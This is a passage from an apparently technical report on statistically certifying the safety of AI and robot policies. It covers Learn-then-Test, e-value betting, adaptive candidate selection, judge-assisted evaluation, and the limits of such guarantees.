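Learn then Test requires developers to fix the testing plan and its length in advance. If they checked an ordinary p-value after every episode and stopped as soon as it fell below 5%, each unsafe policy would have many chances to pass by luck. King's College London (2025) calls the need for a fixed plan a practical obstacle in safety-critical settings, where limiting testing matters most.

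Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, remove it by using e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a bet. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains the idea with a roulette wheel: if you can make money on average by playing, the wheel isn't fair. Here, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that a policy is safe. After each episode, the money is multiplied by

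1 + μ(α − loss)

where μ is the size of the bet. If the policy's risk is at or above α, the gambler can't gain on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Developers can therefore check after every episode and certify the policy as soon as the total reaches 20. With 50 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the threshold is 1,000.

With an α of 1% and a μ of 1, each clean shift multiplies the money by 1.01, so it passes 20 after 302 clean shifts. Being able to check the result at any time requires only three more shifts than the ordinary test. A violation multiplies the money by 0.01, and recovering from that takes 463 clean shifts. With a μ of 0.5, certification takes 601 clean shifts, but recovering from a violation takes only 137. Developers can adjust the bet as evidence comes in, provided they set it before each episode.

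Researchers can also use the totals to decide which policy to test next. In the main version of the method, they usually test the uncertified policy with the largest total, and sometimes pick one at random. Policies that do badly then get fewer episodes, which should reduce the amount of testing and, if the loss measures harm, the harm done.

Zecchin and colleagues tested this on 20 policies for a simulated running robot. The policies came from the same offline algorithm and differed in one hyperparameter, which balanced reward against imitation of the recorded behavior. The permitted chance of certifying any policy below the target was 10%. Over 5,000 test episodes, random selection identified 32% of the policies that met the target, while selection guided mainly by the evidence identified 85%. This is direct evidence that the method can help choose hyperparameters for reinforcement learning,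 but the target was an average reward, so the experiment did not measure how many violations the method would have avoided.

They also chose instructions for a language model, requiring that it make errors in at most 20% of cases. The adaptive method found half of the acceptable instructions within 1,000 tests, while random selection found less than 10%. In the mobile network example, which had 20 candidates, the adaptive method took about 335 tests to find half as many reliable settings as the nonadaptive method found in 2,000.

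Some of these experiments also used a weaker standard, the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of bad settings among those the method returns. This is a poor choice for safety because if one in ten certified policies is unsafe and that policy is also the fastest, developers who pick the fastest will deploy it. Limiting the chance of certifying even one unsafe policy avoids this problem.

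### Uses with language models and agents

Recent uses mostly adjust a model that has already been trained. In *Reliable Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh (2025) lists uses such as choosing how many answers a language model generates and how its instructions are worded, along with uses in recommendation systems and telecommunications. The 2026 monograph by Farzaneh and Simeone likewise leaves out learning rates and other training settings, because trying them requires training the model repeatedly.

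Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, try to reduce the work of checking a model's answers by combining many judgments from an automated evaluator with a few reliable ones. Suppose an AI judge marks 2% of a chatbot's conversations as harmful. In a sample that people also check, the judge marks 2.2% and the people mark 3%. Adding the difference of 0.8 percentage points to the judge's original 2% gives a corrected estimate of 2.8%. If the judge often disagrees with people, this correction becomes noisy, and using the judge can require more human checks than not using it. The method therefore adjusts how much it relies on the judge.

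This saves human labor but doesn't reduce the number of conversations that users have with a bad chatbot. Replacing the judge with a simulator could reduce that exposure, if developers ran some situations in both the simulator and the real environment to measure the difference. Zecchin and colleagues mention simulation-aided testing as a possible extension of their method.

### Who the guarantee protects

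All these methods protect the people who will use or encounter the final system, but they don't limit the harm that other candidates can do to people during the search. SafeOpt's guarantee, by contrast, covers the tests. Farzaneh and Simeone acknowledge that test episodes can cause harm in areas such as driving and surgery, but the adaptive method addresses this only by reducing the number of tests.

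The corrections also do little to discourage a larger search. The number of clean shifts required per policy grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so increasing the candidates from 50 to 500 raises it only from 688 to 917. The maximum total across all tests rises from 34,400 shifts to 458,500. A company could therefore give a valid guarantee for its product after a search that exposed far more people to risk than necessary.

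The 299 clean shifts certify only a fixed policy under conditions like those of the test. If the robot goes on learning, or moves from a quiet building to a crowded one, the guarantee no longer holds. To certify that fewer than 1% of future training runs with the chosen configuration would have a violation, the developers would need 299 clean training runs with different seeds. To certify that accidents happen in fewer than one episode in a million, they would need about 3 million clean episodes, even for a single fixed policy.

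Certifying only a few settings keeps the tests on a real machine short. Testing one policy at five top speeds, from slowest to fastest, would take at most 1,495 shifts and would stop at the first violation.
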